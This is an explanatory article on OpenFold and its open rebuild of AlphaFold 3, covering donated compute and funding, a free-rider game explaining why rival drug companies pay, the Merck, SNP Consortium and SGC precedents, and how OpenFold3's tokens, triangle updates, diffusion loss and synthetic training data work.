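Donated compute means that somebody let OpenFold run its programs on computers they owned or rented, without charging for it. Its value in dollars depends on the price one puts on an hour of computer time. SandboxAQ, a member company, gives the amounts as 40 million hours on ordinary processors (CPUs) to generate data, plus 5 million hours on graphics processors (GPUs) for work other than training the model. Suppose a CPU hour is worth 4 cents and a GPU hour $2.50, which are plausible cloud prices:

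(40 million × $0.04) + (5 million × $2.50) = $1.6 million + $12.5 million = $14.1 million

That is close to AlQuraishi's estimate. But if a GPU hour is worth only $1.25, the total falls to just under $8 million. A cloud provider that values its donation at the price it charges customers will also get a higher figure than it spends running the machines.

Understanding AI argues that $17 million is a modest sum "when split 37 ways". The division gives:

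$17 million ÷ 37 ≈ $460,000 each

This figure indicates the scale, but no member is known to have paid that amount. It is also unclear who the 37 are. The membership announcements before January 2026 account for only 26 companies, or 31 members including supporting companies and academic laboratories. The June 2026 announcement brought the number of companies to 37, so perhaps the eleven added then had already joined by January. Dividing by 26 instead of 37 gives about $650,000 each.

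A bigger problem is that the members are so different. A start-up with a few dozen employees is unlikely to have given as much as Bristol Myers Squibb. If the eight large drug companies had provided everything, their average would be over $2 million, but they certainly didn't. Some of them joined late, and Genentech may have contributed before it left. Supporters outside the membership may have given part of the compute.

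There seems to be no public figure for how much drug companies contributed. Understanding AI says only that the compute came from a wide variety of sources, and OpenFold's announcements name some donors but don't put a value on anyone's contribution. Novo Nordisk provided computing resources to speed up training, and it is the only drug company the announcements single out for this. AWS hosts the training data under a programme that sponsors open datasets. It also says that its cloud computers supported the development of OpenFold3, and in the same statement it mentions working alongside Novo Nordisk. If Novo Nordisk paid AWS for some of that computing time, both companies could reasonably describe it as their contribution.

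Public computing centres may also have provided part of it. Lawrence Livermore helped to build the model, and Jennifer Wei, OpenFold's senior technical lead, has compared the companies' computers with those of national laboratories. Neither fact shows how many hours a public centre supplied, so the drug companies' share of the $17 million could be most of it or a small part.

The cash is easier to trace, though only for OMSF as a whole. Grantable's *Open Molecular Software Foundation*, which collects figures from US tax filings, shows these amounts:

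| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.6 million | $1.2 million |
| 2023 | $3.0 million | $2.4 million |
| 2024 | $5.4 million | $5.3 million |

Revenue over three years totaled about $10 million, which OpenFold shared with projects that simulate molecules or predict how the body handles a drug. This total would not normally include donated computer time, because US tax filings leave out donated services.

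Not all the revenue came from companies, either. Granted AI's *Open Molecular Software Foundation*, another summary of official data, lists $6.1 million in awards from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. *The Open Molecular Software Foundation (OMSF) and the Growing Role of Open-Source Software* (Čondić-Jurkić, Alibay and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges both company contributions and public grants, including $3.7 million from a federal health agency for a different project. In December 2025 OpenFold also thanked philanthropic partners.

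So the members' cash contributions to OpenFold must have been much smaller than the compute's estimated value of $17 million. Even if every dollar OMSF received in 2024 had been an OpenFold membership fee, the total would be less than a third of that. The cash still matters, because donated compute can't be used to pay engineers. Companies also sometimes lend employees to OMSF's projects, which the $17 million doesn't include either.

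### What do the academics get?

The most obvious benefit is computing power, which companies restrict less than national laboratories do. Wei told Understanding AI that the laboratories limit jobs to a day or a week. For a longer training run, researchers have to save their progress, stop and wait for another turn. On the companies' computers the run can keep going, which makes large runs easier to manage.

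Members' money also lets OpenFold employ experienced engineers such as Wei. OMSF's 2024 filing lists three software scientists who earned between about $133,000 and $145,000, far more than a postdoctoral researcher usually gets at a US university. In December 2025 OpenFold hired Jan Domanski from CHARM Therapeutics, a member company, as senior science lead. He had led the development of a co-folding model called DragonFold there. Membership can also help a company find staff. According to the foundation's 2022 proposal, several researchers from its Open Force Field project had taken jobs with companies that supported it.

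Drug companies can also tell the academics how well a model works on real projects. Lukas Jarosch, the PhD student working on OpenFold3, said it is hard to design a test that resembles actual drug research. Through the consortium, companies can try a model on their own unpublished structures and give OpenFold private feedback.

According to the foundation's proposal, a nonprofit intermediary helps because companies that can't easily share information with each other can share it with OMSF. Its Open Force Field project had already organised a joint test on public and private data. When Apheris joined OpenFold in July 2025, OpenFold said the company's technology would let it test models on members' private data without exposing the data. Such tests should improve the models, but they won't help outsiders judge them unless the companies agree to publish the scores.

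Jarosch said that AlQuraishi has "a lot of strings" to pull to keep such a large project running. Organising it may have slowed the work. The company Chai Discovery released a partial replication of AlphaFold 3 in September 2024, more than a year before OpenFold's first preview.

AlQuraishi could have started a company instead. He told Understanding AI that he stayed in academia partly because he wanted to work on basic questions that might not make money for a long time. He eventually wants to simulate an entire living cell on a computer, and he doubts investors would wait decades for that. Watching companies restrict access to their language models also made him "more of a true open source advocate".

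The consortium protects him from investors, but its members have commercial interests too. In *OpenFold3 Released* (Dogum, 2025), Sherman says OpenFold's planned additions include binding affinity, the design of new molecules and the water around a protein. Drug companies need all of these now. Some would also be useful for simulating a cell, but the members have no obvious reason to pay for the rest of the work needed to simulate one.

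## Why would rival drug companies pay for a model anyone may use?

Any drug company can download OpenFold's models, even if it gives OpenFold nothing. Economists call such a model a public good because people can use it without paying, and one person's use leaves no less of it for others. Every drug company would like a good open model to exist, and would like somebody else to pay for it. If they all wait for somebody else, nobody builds the model, which is known as the free-rider problem.

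### A game with ten companies

Suppose a model costs $20 million to build and would be worth $6 million to each of ten drug companies. The companies that agree to pay split the cost equally, and all ten can use the model. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Companies that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | −$14 million | $6 million |
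| 3 | $6.7 million | −$0.7 million | $6 million |
| 4 | $5 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| 5 | $4 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| 10 | $2 million | $4 million | (none left) |

The model is well worth building, since it would cost $20 million and bring the ten companies a total of $60 million. But no company would build it alone, because at least four must split the cost to avoid losing money.

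No company in a group of exactly four gains by leaving. If one pulls out, the other three would lose money by continuing, so they stop, and the company that left has no model. In a group of five, a company does better by leaving, because the other four still come out ahead and continue. The company that left gets the model free and gains $6 million instead of $2 million. Companies in any larger group have the same incentive to leave. The two stable outcomes are therefore that four companies pay and the other six use the model free, or that nobody pays. Every company would rather be one of the six, so the talks could easily end with nobody paying.

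More generally, if k companies split a cost of C equally and the model is worth b to each of them, each gains when b is greater than C/k. A company would pay the full $20 million alone only if the model were worth more than that to it. If the model were worth less than $2 million to each company, they would lose money even if all ten split the cost.

OpenFold has 37 member companies and was still adding them in June 2026, which looks like neither of the stable outcomes. But the game can produce a large group if members get something that outsiders don't. Say this extra is worth $3 million to each company. When all ten pay, a company that left would save $2 million and lose $3 million, so it stays. The model's $6 million value doesn't affect that decision, because the company would get the model either way. A company stays as long as the extra is worth more to it than its share of the cost,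 which falls as the group grows.

If the member companies split OpenFold's $17 million of computing evenly, membership would have to be worth about $460,000 to each. A few months' head start might be worth that much to a large drug company. It probably wouldn't be to a start-up, though a start-up is unlikely to have paid that much.

### Price, early access and votes

Sharing OpenFold's costs is probably cheaper than licensing a closed model, as Understanding AI argues. In Isomorphic's first two partnerships, Eli Lilly agreed to pay $45 million up front and Novartis $37.5 million, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Isomorphic Labs signs AI drug discovery deals with Novartis, Lilly*. These sums are roughly 100 and 80 times the $460,000 average, but the comparison is rough because they also covered work on new drugs.

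Even if a licence would cost far more than membership, that explains only why companies want OpenFold to exist. Each company would still spend least by letting the others pay. They also have other free models, such as Boltz-1, which a laboratory at MIT released under an open licence in November 2024. Its developers write in a16z's *Science at the speed of inference* that scientists at all of the 20 largest drug companies now use their models. The developers have an interest in saying so, and a16z is an investor in Boltz, but the models are certainly popular. OpenFold announced four of its eight large drug-company members after Boltz-1 came out. These four could already use a model of the AlphaFold 3 type for free, so they must have wanted something more from OpenFold.

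The obvious possible reasons to pay are early access and votes, which only members get. Their value depends on the company. Absci's chief AI officer mentioned OpenFold's antibody work when Absci joined, but a member without antibody projects would get little from voting for that work.

Some members also gain experience by helping to train the model. The best-documented case is Novo Nordisk, whose staff describe their work in *How Novo Nordisk, Columbia University and AWS collaborated to create OpenFold3* (Granata, Moos and colleagues). They built a secure workspace on Amazon's cloud for the Columbia researchers and used it to compute more than a million sequence alignments a day. Switching to newer processors halved the alignment software's running time and cut its cost by 55%. They then ran training jobs on up to 256 graphics processors. The work left Novo Nordisk with engineers who had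 helped train a co-folding model at full scale, and with a workspace it can set up again in under two hours. A company that waits for the release gets the weights without this experience, which is useful for adapting the model, as Novo Nordisk plans to do.

### Competing on drugs and data

Lucas Nivon, who runs Cyrus Biotechnology and co-founded the consortium, gave a different reason in 2022. He told GeekWire (*Biotech startups join AWS and other partners in open source project*) that it made no sense for companies to repeat each other's work, "especially if it doesn’t give any one company a competitive advantage". He has since said he wants OpenFold to become a standard, as the free operating system Linux is for technology companies.

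The idea is that drug companies earn their money from patented molecules, not from software that predicts structures, so a cheap shared tool saves them all money without giving away anything they sell. Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, calls this "pre-competitive collaboration". But the companies guard their data. "Data is gold in drug discovery", Sherman told Dogum, because a leak can wipe out years of work overnight. The companies in the AISB Network build on OpenFold's public model but have no plans to let outsiders use the version trained on their own structures, according to Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, an extract from a report in Nature.

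This argument explains why a company might not mind helping its rivals, but not why it would pay for a model it could use for free. It also assumes that the tool doesn't give any company an advantage, which may stop being true as the tools improve. If a closed model can find drugs that an open one misses, the companies with access to it will have an edge. Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson presumably think Isomorphic's technology might give them one.

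An open model could also help companies bargain with a closed supplier. Suppose a closed model is worth $30 million to a company. If the company has no alternative, the supplier can charge almost all of that. If there is a free model worth $20 million to the company, the supplier can charge no more than the difference, $10 million. The company is $20 million better off even if it buys the closed model and never runs the free one. But if the closed model improves until it is worth $100 million, the supplier can charge up to $80 million, so the open model has to stay close to the best closed one to keep prices down. Companies that paid nothing toward the open model also benefit from this as much as those that paid.

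The last proposed answer is that academics wouldn't have built a closed model. Understanding AI describes openness as a compromise with them, and Lukas Jarosch, the PhD student on the project, told the newsletter that OpenFold has no plans to branch out "into anything commercial". But Claus Wilke, the biologist in Texas, said that researchers who predict how strongly drugs bind have kept their code to themselves because they hoped to make money from it, which has held the subject back for decades. Even Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory is helping the AISB Network with its private version, so the academics seem willing to work on closed models as long as the one underneath stays open. That condition explains why the drug companies couldn't buy OpenFold for themselves, but not why each of them decided to contribute.

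### Is Google the reason?

The most direct support for the Google explanation outside Understanding AI comes from a 2025 podcast, *An AI Collaborative that Welcomes All into the Fold*. Its guest was Brian Weitzner of Outpace Bio, another of the consortium's founders. The programme makers' summary calls OpenFold "a response to the restricted commercial access to DeepMind’s AlphaFold platform". This is good evidence about why the founders started OpenFold, but weaker evidence about why large drug companies joined, because Outpace is a small biotech firm.

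Scientists at those companies give other reasons. In OpenFold's October 2025 announcement, Peter Clark of Novo Nordisk welcomed a model that the wider community could use, adapt and improve. Christina Taylor of Bayer Crop Science said that Bayer could train OpenFold3 further on its internal data and build it into its own research software. Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025) quotes three more scientists on why their companies train a private model together. Paul Mortenson of Astex wanted models that reflect the problems chemists face every day. Payal Sheth of Bristol Myers Squibb said that several companies' data could achieve what no single company's could, and Hans Bitter of Takeda hoped for better predictions of binding. Of these three companies, Astex and Bristol Myers Squibb also belong to OpenFold.

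None of these people mentions Google, and neither does Novo Nordisk's long account of its work on OpenFold3. The omission is weak evidence about their motives, because companies approve such statements carefully, and one that might want a deal with Isomorphic has good reason not to complain in public about Isomorphic's owner.

Clark and Taylor want a model they can alter, train on private data and build into their own systems. AlphaFold 3's terms do not allow these uses, but neither would the terms of most closed models, whoever made them. Their comments therefore suggest the companies want to avoid relying on any outside supplier, of which Google is the most prominent.

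Johnson & Johnson has also bought from Google's side. It already belonged to OpenFold and was a founding member of the AISB Network's private project when Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on 20 January 2026 that it would work with Johnson & Johnson on several drug targets. Isomorphic makes the predictions and designs the molecules, while Johnson & Johnson tests them and develops the successful ones further.

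Johnson & Johnson signed that agreement, so it can't be determined to keep away from Google. It appears to be hedging, with a stake in an open model, a shared private one and a closed one, because it doesn't know which kind will turn out best. The three may also do different jobs. Isomorphic's chief research officer, Sarah Skerratt, said the partnership would take on targets that have been hard to drug. Johnson & Johnson's own scientists could use OpenFold3 for everything else.

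Only one of the eight large drug companies in OpenFold, Johnson & Johnson, has announced a deal with Isomorphic, which is too few to show a pattern. Isomorphic's other large partners, Lilly and Novartis, aren't on OpenFold's published member lists. The other seven companies in OpenFold may be avoiding Isomorphic, or may not have been offered terms they liked.

### Merck and the gene databases

Drug companies had paid for public goods before, in one case to compete with a private supplier. In the early 1990s two American firms, Human Genome Sciences and Incyte, were building private databases of gene fragments, short sequences copied from genes active in human cells. Drug companies wanted the fragments as clues to new drug targets.

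*Intellectual Property Issues in Genomics* (Eisenberg, 1996) describes the terms on which companies sold access to genomic sequences. SmithKline Beecham agreed to pay Human Genome Sciences $125 million for three years of exclusive access. Human Genome Sciences let academics see its unpublished sequences only if they gave it exclusive rights to develop any resulting products. Incyte sold access more widely. Pfizer and Upjohn each signed agreements with Incyte worth $20–25 million, part of which bought Incyte shares.

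In September 1994 Merck, which had no such deal, announced that it would pay Washington University in St Louis to sequence gene fragments and publish them immediately. Nobody would have advance access, according to Human Genome News' *Collaborations Multiply Research, Commercial Benefits* (1996), which lists a Merck scientist as the project's contact. The project cost Merck less than $10 million.

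In the game, Merck was the company that valued the public good at more than its entire cost. It spent less than half of what Pfizer or Upjohn had committed to Incyte, so it could come out ahead even if every rival used the results free. Openness helped keep the cost down. Washington University already had a sequencing centre built with public money, and Merck paid nominal prices for other things it needed that would have been expensive if it had been building a private database. OpenFold benefits similarly when academics work on its models and companies donate computing time.

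Merck explained that the fragments would lead to drugs only after a great deal of basic research, which academics were better placed to do. It expected to win its share of the resulting products. Some observers suspected that it also wanted to reduce the value of what its competitors had bought. As Eisenberg put it, "One firm's research tool may be another firm's end product". Whatever its motives, Merck had little to lose because it made its money from patented small molecules.

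By early 1996 the project had published more than 220,000 sequences, over 75% of the human gene fragments in the main public database. BioWorld later reported that the total would pass 400,000 by the end of that year. Companies often downloaded the entire database anonymously, so competitors couldn't see what they were looking for. Drug companies today have the same reason to run a folding model on their own computers.

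But the private databases survived. In October 1994 established genomics firms dismissed Merck's plan as "a day late and a dollar short", according to BioCentury's *Merck's move met with disdain* (1994), and for the next two years they were largely right. Seven of Incyte's first eight subscribers signed up after Merck's announcement. One of them, Abbott, made what Incyte called its largest commitment from a subscriber so far, though the price included extra work on microbes. The private firms had more sequences, better annotations and better software, and they could add everything Merck published to their own databases, so the public database could never overtake theirs.

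This suggests that an open model may not hold down the price of a closed one. Isomorphic can likewise learn from whatever OpenFold publishes, while OpenFold gets nothing back. Merck's project did influence its rivals somewhat. A Human Genome Sciences executive told BioWorld that the stir over Merck had helped prompt the company to announce that scientists would soon have access to its data. By 1996 Human Genome Sciences and SmithKline Beecham had also agreed to bring in four more drug companies, although their original exclusive term was running out anyway.

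### Ten companies and a charity

The SNP Consortium, launched in April 1999, is closer to the ten-company game. SNPs (single nucleotide polymorphisms) are places in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter of DNA. Researchers wanted a map of them to help find genes involved in disease. BioWorld reported that the companies were "looking nervously" at Genset, a Paris firm that planned to have a private map of 60,000 SNPs by the end of the year. The companies also wanted to stop smaller firms from patenting the discoveries and restricting research, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Consortium to map SNPs for clinical application*.

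The SNP Consortium (1999) told the US National Institutes of Health that ten drug companies had each promised $3 million and that the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, had promised $14 million. Without the charity, each company's share of the $44 million would have been $4.4 million. Doing the work alone would have cost a company tens of millions, according to Russo in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms*. The consortium had also considered waiting for academic projects, or leaving the work to specialist firms and buying licences afterwards, but it judged the existing projects inadequate.

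Unlike OpenFold, the consortium gave its members no early access to the data, so early access can't be essential to this kind of arrangement. Members did help run the project. Each company paid a fixed amount and could withdraw only if the work fell short of its targets. The limit on withdrawal helps keep companies from leaving after others have committed, but it doesn't address companies that never join.

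The consortium also tried to stop anyone else from patenting its discoveries. It filed patent applications to establish when it had found each SNP, then converted them into public registrations that gave up the right to a patent. It withheld each SNP until it knew its position on the genome, because publishing too early might have helped somebody else patent it.

*How did the SGC get formed?* (Edwards, 2013) reports that the consortium aimed to find 300,000 SNPs in two years and found 1.8 million. In 2005 it was still coordinating donations of $100,000 each from Pfizer and Bristol Myers Squibb to a later public map of human genetic variation.

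Half of the SNP Consortium's founding companies had already bought private genetic data. SmithKline Beecham had a $125 million deal with Human Genome Sciences. Pfizer and Roche had subscribed to Incyte's databases, as had Hoechst and Zeneca, which became part of the founding members Hoechst Marion Roussel and AstraZeneca. The private databases held gene fragments rather than SNPs, so the companies weren't paying twice for the same thing. But they evidently saw no contradiction in buying from closed suppliers while helping to pay for open data, as Johnson & Johnson does now.

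### Protein structures without a private rival

The success of the SNP Consortium led directly to the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), which publishes protein structures, the kind of data that folding models learn from. Edwards, its chief executive, traces the SGC to 1999, when Rob Cooke of Glaxo Wellcome suggested the idea to other drug companies. It opened in 2004. The main aims were to avoid repeating work and speed up early research. Edwards's account doesn't mention any company, comparable to Genset or Google, that was about to lock up the world's protein structures.

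According to Singer's *Uncovering the Mysteries of the Human Genome for the World to Use* (2014), nine of the twelve largest drug companies had invested nearly $100 million by 2014. Governments and charities also paid. UIDP's *Open Science in Cross-Sector Partnerships* explains that members can nominate proteins for study, help choose the board and send their own scientists to work in the laboratories. Only those who pay get these benefits, which are much like the votes and close contact with researchers that OpenFold offers.

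Edwards told SciBX (2014) that a company could get $1 of research by spending $1 in-house, or $10 or more by spending it in the consortium and its network. It was his job to attract funders, but the reasoning is sound if others pay for most of the work. Most drug projects fail, and Dafydd Owen, a chemist at Pfizer, said in The Conduit's *'Open science' can be a miracle cure for drug research* that anything that lowered the failure rate would be "a good investment for us".

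The SGC had published more than 1,300 structures by the time Lilly and Pfizer joined in a $48.9 million funding round, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *SGC provides funding of US$49m to support drug discovery*. It also releases compounds without patents. University of Toronto Magazine's *A Better Path to Drug Discovery* reported that more than 25 companies started research on one of these compounds, and that several had drugs in mid-stage clinical trials. The magazine belongs to Edwards's university, and a compound chosen as a success story is unlikely to be typical.

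Drug companies have funded the SGC for two decades without a dominant supplier to escape, which makes it the strongest precedent against Google as the main explanation. Some of the companies that paid into OpenFold had already funded shared research. SGC's *FAQ for Non-Scientists* lists Bayer and Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen among its funders, and Bayer and Bristol Myers Squibb were among the ten founders of the SNP Consortium. Google's restrictions gave these companies a stronger reason to continue the practice with OpenFold, and probably contributed to their wanting a model they could alter and keep.

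But OpenFold's members have taken on a longer commitment than Merck or the founders of the SNP Consortium did. A published gene sequence stays useful, and both of those projects could largely finish in two years. A folding model falls behind as soon as somebody trains a better one, so the companies will have to keep paying for new versions if they want an open alternative to whatever Isomorphic builds next.

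## How was AlphaFold 3 rebuilt in the open?

OpenFold's developers rebuilt AlphaFold 3 from DeepMind's published description. They wrote their own code, assembled their own training data and trained new weights, so Google's terms don't apply to the resulting model, OpenFold3. By March 2026 they had released the code, data and weights for commercial use, although they still call the model a preview.

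### Practice on AlphaFold 2

When the team rebuilt AlphaFold 2, it could check its version against the working model DeepMind had already released. The team recomputed 16 million alignments, according to The Decoder, and published them as OpenProteinSet.

The paper *OpenProteinSet* reports that the team tested its training code by retraining the model on 44 A100s, a type of NVIDIA graphics processor, and trying it on 90 protein segments from the 2022 CASP contest. The new model averaged 73.8 out of 100 on a standard measure of backbone accuracy, against 74.6 for AlphaFold 2, and did at least as well on exactly half the segments. It still depended partly on DeepMind's model, because its training data included structures for 270,000 proteins that the team had predicted with DeepMind's weights. Training a separate model to make those predictions would have cost too much.

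The developers could also study how the model learned, which DeepMind's release did not allow. The review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* reports that they found the model tended to learn in a similar order across separate training runs, starting with a one-dimensional version of each structure.

Other researchers used the public training data to investigate AlphaFold 2 itself. Some proteins can switch between two folds, and one group wanted to know whether AlphaFold 2 inferred both folds from the sequence or had memorized them. DeepMind had not released its training set, so the group searched OpenFold's list of 132,000 protein chains and found all of its fold-switching proteins there. The group's conclusion became the title of its paper, *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*.

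The team had less to work from with AlphaFold 3, because for the first six months it had only the paper and pseudocode. Even after DeepMind released the weights, the team relied on an academic collaborator for the AlphaFold 3 results it used for comparison, according to the OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report*.

### Turning a protein and a drug into tokens

Suppose a chemist wants to predict how a drug with 20 non-hydrogen atoms binds to a small protein with 100 amino acids. AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3 both start by dividing the input into tokens, the units the network processes. Each amino acid and each of those 20 atoms becomes one token, for a total of 120, as in an example from EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute.

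One token can stand for all the atoms in a standard amino acid, but a drug's atoms have no standard arrangement, so the network gives each one its own token. It does the same for the atoms in chemically modified amino acids.

The network keeps two sets of numbers. One is a list with 384 numbers for each token. The other is the pair representation, a table with 128 numbers for every pair of tokens. For this example the table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries:

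- 10,000 entries pair one amino acid with another;
- 400 pair one drug atom with another;
- 4,000 pair an amino acid with a drug atom.

The last group matters most to the chemist, because it is where the network builds up its description of how the drug sits in the protein.

### Reading the alignment

The network next adds evidence from related proteins. According to a lecture at Princeton University (2026), it can take an alignment of up to about 16,000 sequences and the measured structures of up to four related proteins, called templates.

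AlphaFold 3 processes the alignment in only four blocks, compared with 48 in AlphaFold 2. These blocks transfer the alignment's evidence to the pair table, and the network then discards the alignment. If two positions in the protein have changed together during evolution, their entry in the pair table must already record it.

Experiments on the AlphaFold 2 design provide some evidence that this is enough. In *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, Hayes and Krishnan (2025) disabled parts of the first OpenFold one at a time and measured how much its predictions worsened on 154 proteins. Erasing the final version of the alignment table just before the network built the shape had little effect on most proteins, but erasing the pair table ruined the predictions.

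They also found that predictions for most proteins became much worse when the model skipped column attention, a step in which the aligned sequences exchange information. This seems to conflict with the design of AlphaFold 3, which has no such step, but disabling part of a finished model is a harsh test. A network trained without column attention can learn to get the same evidence another way, and AlphaFold 3's accuracy suggests that it did.

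### Checking the triangles

The pair table now passes through 48 blocks of its own. Their main job is to make the entries consistent with one another, using the triangle rule described earlier for AlphaFold 2. Leaving out some scaling steps, one of the triangle updates is:

zᵢⱼ ← zᵢⱼ + Σₖ aᵢₖ × bⱼₖ

Here zᵢⱼ is the table's entry for tokens i and j, and k stands for each of the 120 tokens in turn. The network calculates a and b from the existing entries for the other two sides of the triangle, i–k and j–k. The Σ means the network adds up the results for every k.

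Suppose the table already indicates that the protein's 30th and 72nd amino acids are close together, and that the drug's fifth atom is next to amino acid 72. Then the drug atom can't be far from amino acid 30, and the update adds this evidence to the entry for that pair. Evidence from the alignment concerns only the protein, but through triangles like this one it can also help to place the drug.

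These updates take a lot of computation. With 120 tokens, one update covers 120³, or about 1.7 million, combinations of i, j and k, and doubling the number of tokens multiplies that by eight. Abramson and colleagues therefore trained AlphaFold 3 on crops, which are pieces cut from larger structures. The crops had 384 tokens at first, then 640 and finally 768. Even with 768 tokens, one update covers about 450 million combinations.

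In its tests, the OpenFold3 Team sent the result back through this part of the network ten more times. The pair table and the list of tokens then go to the diffusion module, which produces the atom positions.

### Training the model to remove noise

The diffusion module learns by recovering the true positions of atoms that the training program has randomly displaced. For each example, the program picks a noise level, which sets roughly how far the atoms move. The module estimates the true positions from the scrambled ones, the pair table and the token list. The program scores the estimate with a number called the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

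OpenFold3's developers followed AlphaFold 3's published training method. The main part of its loss appears in *General Multimodal Protein Design Enables DNA-Encoding of Chemistry* (2026), a paper on a later model that largely reuses it:

L = [(t̂² + σ²) / (t̂ + σ)²] × M + S

The symbols mean the following:

- **L** is the loss. A perfect estimate would bring it close to zero.
- **t̂** is the noise level, roughly how many ångströms the program moved the atoms in each direction.
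- **σ** is a constant, set at 16, that reflects how widely atoms are spread out in the training structures.
- **M** is the weighted mean squared error in the atom positions.
- **S** is the smooth lDDT loss, which measures errors in the distances between atoms.

M is like the ligand RMSD without the square root, applied to the whole complex. Apart from a constant factor, and with d again standing for the error in each atom's position:

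M = (w₁d₁² + w₂d₂² + … + wₙdₙ²) / n

The weights w allow errors in some kinds of atom to count for more than errors in others.

The fraction in front of M weights it according to the noise level, t̂. When t̂ is 16, the same as σ, the fraction is 512/1,024, or one half. It rises towards 1 when the noise is much smaller or larger than that. At 1 ångström, for example, it is 257/289, or about 0.89.

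S is a smooth version of the lDDT score used to judge finished predictions. *OXtal* (2025) explains that it replaces each of lDDT's four pass-or-fail limits with an S-shaped curve. At the 1-ångström limit, a distance that is wrong by 0.9 ångströms normally scores 1 and one that is wrong by 1.1 scores 0, but on the curve they score about 0.52 and 0.48. The program subtracts the average score from 1 to get a loss.

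The curve is necessary because training makes tiny changes to the weights. Under a pass-or-fail rule, most of these changes would leave the score the same, so the score couldn't be used to identify which ones were improvements.

The full AlphaFold 3 loss also has a term for the length of any chemical bond between the ligand and the protein, as *Protenix-Mini* (2025) describes. This term matters only for the minority of drugs that form such a bond.

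The range of noise levels lets one network learn both fine detail and overall shape. With a little noise, the atoms are nearly in place and the network has to get the bond lengths and angles right. With a lot of noise, almost nothing of the structure is left, so the network has to work out the general arrangement from the pair table. AlphaFold 2 needed penalties for impossible chemistry. AlphaFold 3's developers found they could mostly drop them, although the handedness errors mentioned earlier show that the network doesn't always learn the rules of chemistry.

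### From random positions to a ranked prediction

To predict how the chemist's drug binds, the program starts from random atom positions. In each cycle, it adds a little noise, uses the network to estimate the true positions, and moves the atoms part of the way towards the estimate. The noise level falls with each cycle.

BLOPIG's blog post *Analyzing AlphaFold 3’s Diffusion Trajectory* follows the atoms through the diffusion process and reports that their arrangement remains physically implausible for most of it. A proper shape emerges only in the last steps, when the noise is low.

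A separate part of the network estimates how accurate the finished structure is, giving a confidence score for each atom and an expected error for each pair of tokens. The diffusion module learns from one noise-removing step at a time, so ordinary training never produces a complete structure for the confidence part to assess. DeepMind therefore ran a shortened version of the whole process during training, compared the resulting structure with the true one, and taught the confidence part to predict the errors.

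The usual 25 predictions come from five random starts with five samples each. DeepMind ranked predictions by confidence, with some added rules. In its PoseBusters test, it divided a structure's score by 100 if the ligand had the wrong handedness or overlapped with the protein, which in practice put that structure at the bottom of the ranking.

Ranking has been a weakness of OpenFold3. The OpenFold3 Team scored both the structure the model ranked first and the best structure it generated, which can be identified only by comparison with the measured structure. OpenFold3 trailed AlphaFold 3 by more on the first score than on the second, so it often generates a good pose but ranks a worse one first. A drug company can't correct the ranking this way, because it uses the model when it has no measured structure.

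### What OpenFold3 learned from

OpenFold reports that it trained the first preview on more than 300,000 measured structures and over 13 million synthetic (model-predicted) ones. NVIDIA, which also distributes OpenFold3, counts about 400,000 measured structures. Both counts of measured structures are higher than the PDB's total of about 200,000, probably because one PDB entry can supply several training structures.

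For the second preview, the team made the main synthetic set as follows:

1. It took protein sequences from MGnify, a public database of sequences found in environmental samples such as soil and seawater. It grouped similar sequences and used one from each group that had at least three members.
2. It computed alignments for about 15 million of these sequences. For 10 million of them it used a faster method, and it discarded about 2 million that had too few relatives.
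3. It predicted two structures for each of the remaining 13 million, one with templates and one without. It used its own OpenFold code with DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 weights.
4. It kept whichever of the two had the higher confidence score.

The team also added about 125,000 RNA structures, which it predicted with the first OpenFold3 preview.

Training the new model on AlphaFold 2's predictions exposes it to a far wider range of proteins than the PDB contains, because AlphaFold 2 is accurate on many proteins whose structures nobody has measured.

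Training on older models' predictions also helps correct a fault of diffusion models, which tend to predict compact structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 and its multi-protein version usually draw these stretches as long, loose loops. The loops aren't accurate either, but a biologist can see at a glance that they mean "no fixed structure". Abramson and colleagues trained AlphaFold 3 on these predictions, which greatly reduced the false compact structures, and OpenFold3's training data includes a similar set.

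However, the new model also learns the old one's mistakes. Filtering out low-confidence predictions removes some of these mistakes, but not the ones the old model made with high confidence. For example, a protein that switches between two folds will appear in the synthetic set in only one of them.

After training the second preview, the team discovered that mathematical software on its AMD processors had produced structures with faulty chemistry in the RNA training set. The team has published a corrected set, but the second preview's weights come from the flawed one.

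Nearly all the synthetic structures are single proteins with nothing bound to them, because AlphaFold 2 can't predict ligands. They help OpenFold3 predict the shape of the protein and its pocket. To predict the drug's pose, OpenFold3 still relies on the few suitable examples in the PDB, since Google's terms prohibit training on AlphaFold 3's predictions. Because its training data includes AlphaFold 2's predictions, OpenFold3 also depends partly on Google's work.

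### Why it was harder the second time

AlphaFold 3 handles many more kinds of molecule than AlphaFold 2, and it learns some things faster than others. Abramson and colleagues found that accuracy within single chains reached 97% of its peak in the first 20,000 training steps, while accuracy on how proteins fit together took 60,000 steps to reach the same level.

Some abilities got worse while others were still improving, probably because of overfitting. When the network has few examples of something, it starts to memorise them and does worse on new cases. Stopping training early would leave the slower abilities underdeveloped, but continuing would make the faster ones worse. DeepMind dealt with this by changing how often each type of example came up. It then chose the final version by a weighted average of many scores, so any choice of weights favoured some types of molecule over others.

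This made short training runs less informative. The first OpenFold learned so quickly that one was enough to judge most design changes. A short run of OpenFold3 would give a fair idea of how well it folds single proteins, but could be misleading about how well it fits molecules together.

The two previews may show such a trade-off. OpenFold describes the first as the only open model to match AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules. The second is better overall, but in the technical report it performs slightly worse than AlphaFold 3 on DNA and RNA alone. The difference could also come from the flawed RNA structures, or from the team's use of different benchmarks for the two previews.

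DeepMind's paper also left out some of the tricks behind AlphaFold 3. OpenFold's Woody Sherman told Science News that some were known only to the model's creators. Others were technical settings that nobody had written down.

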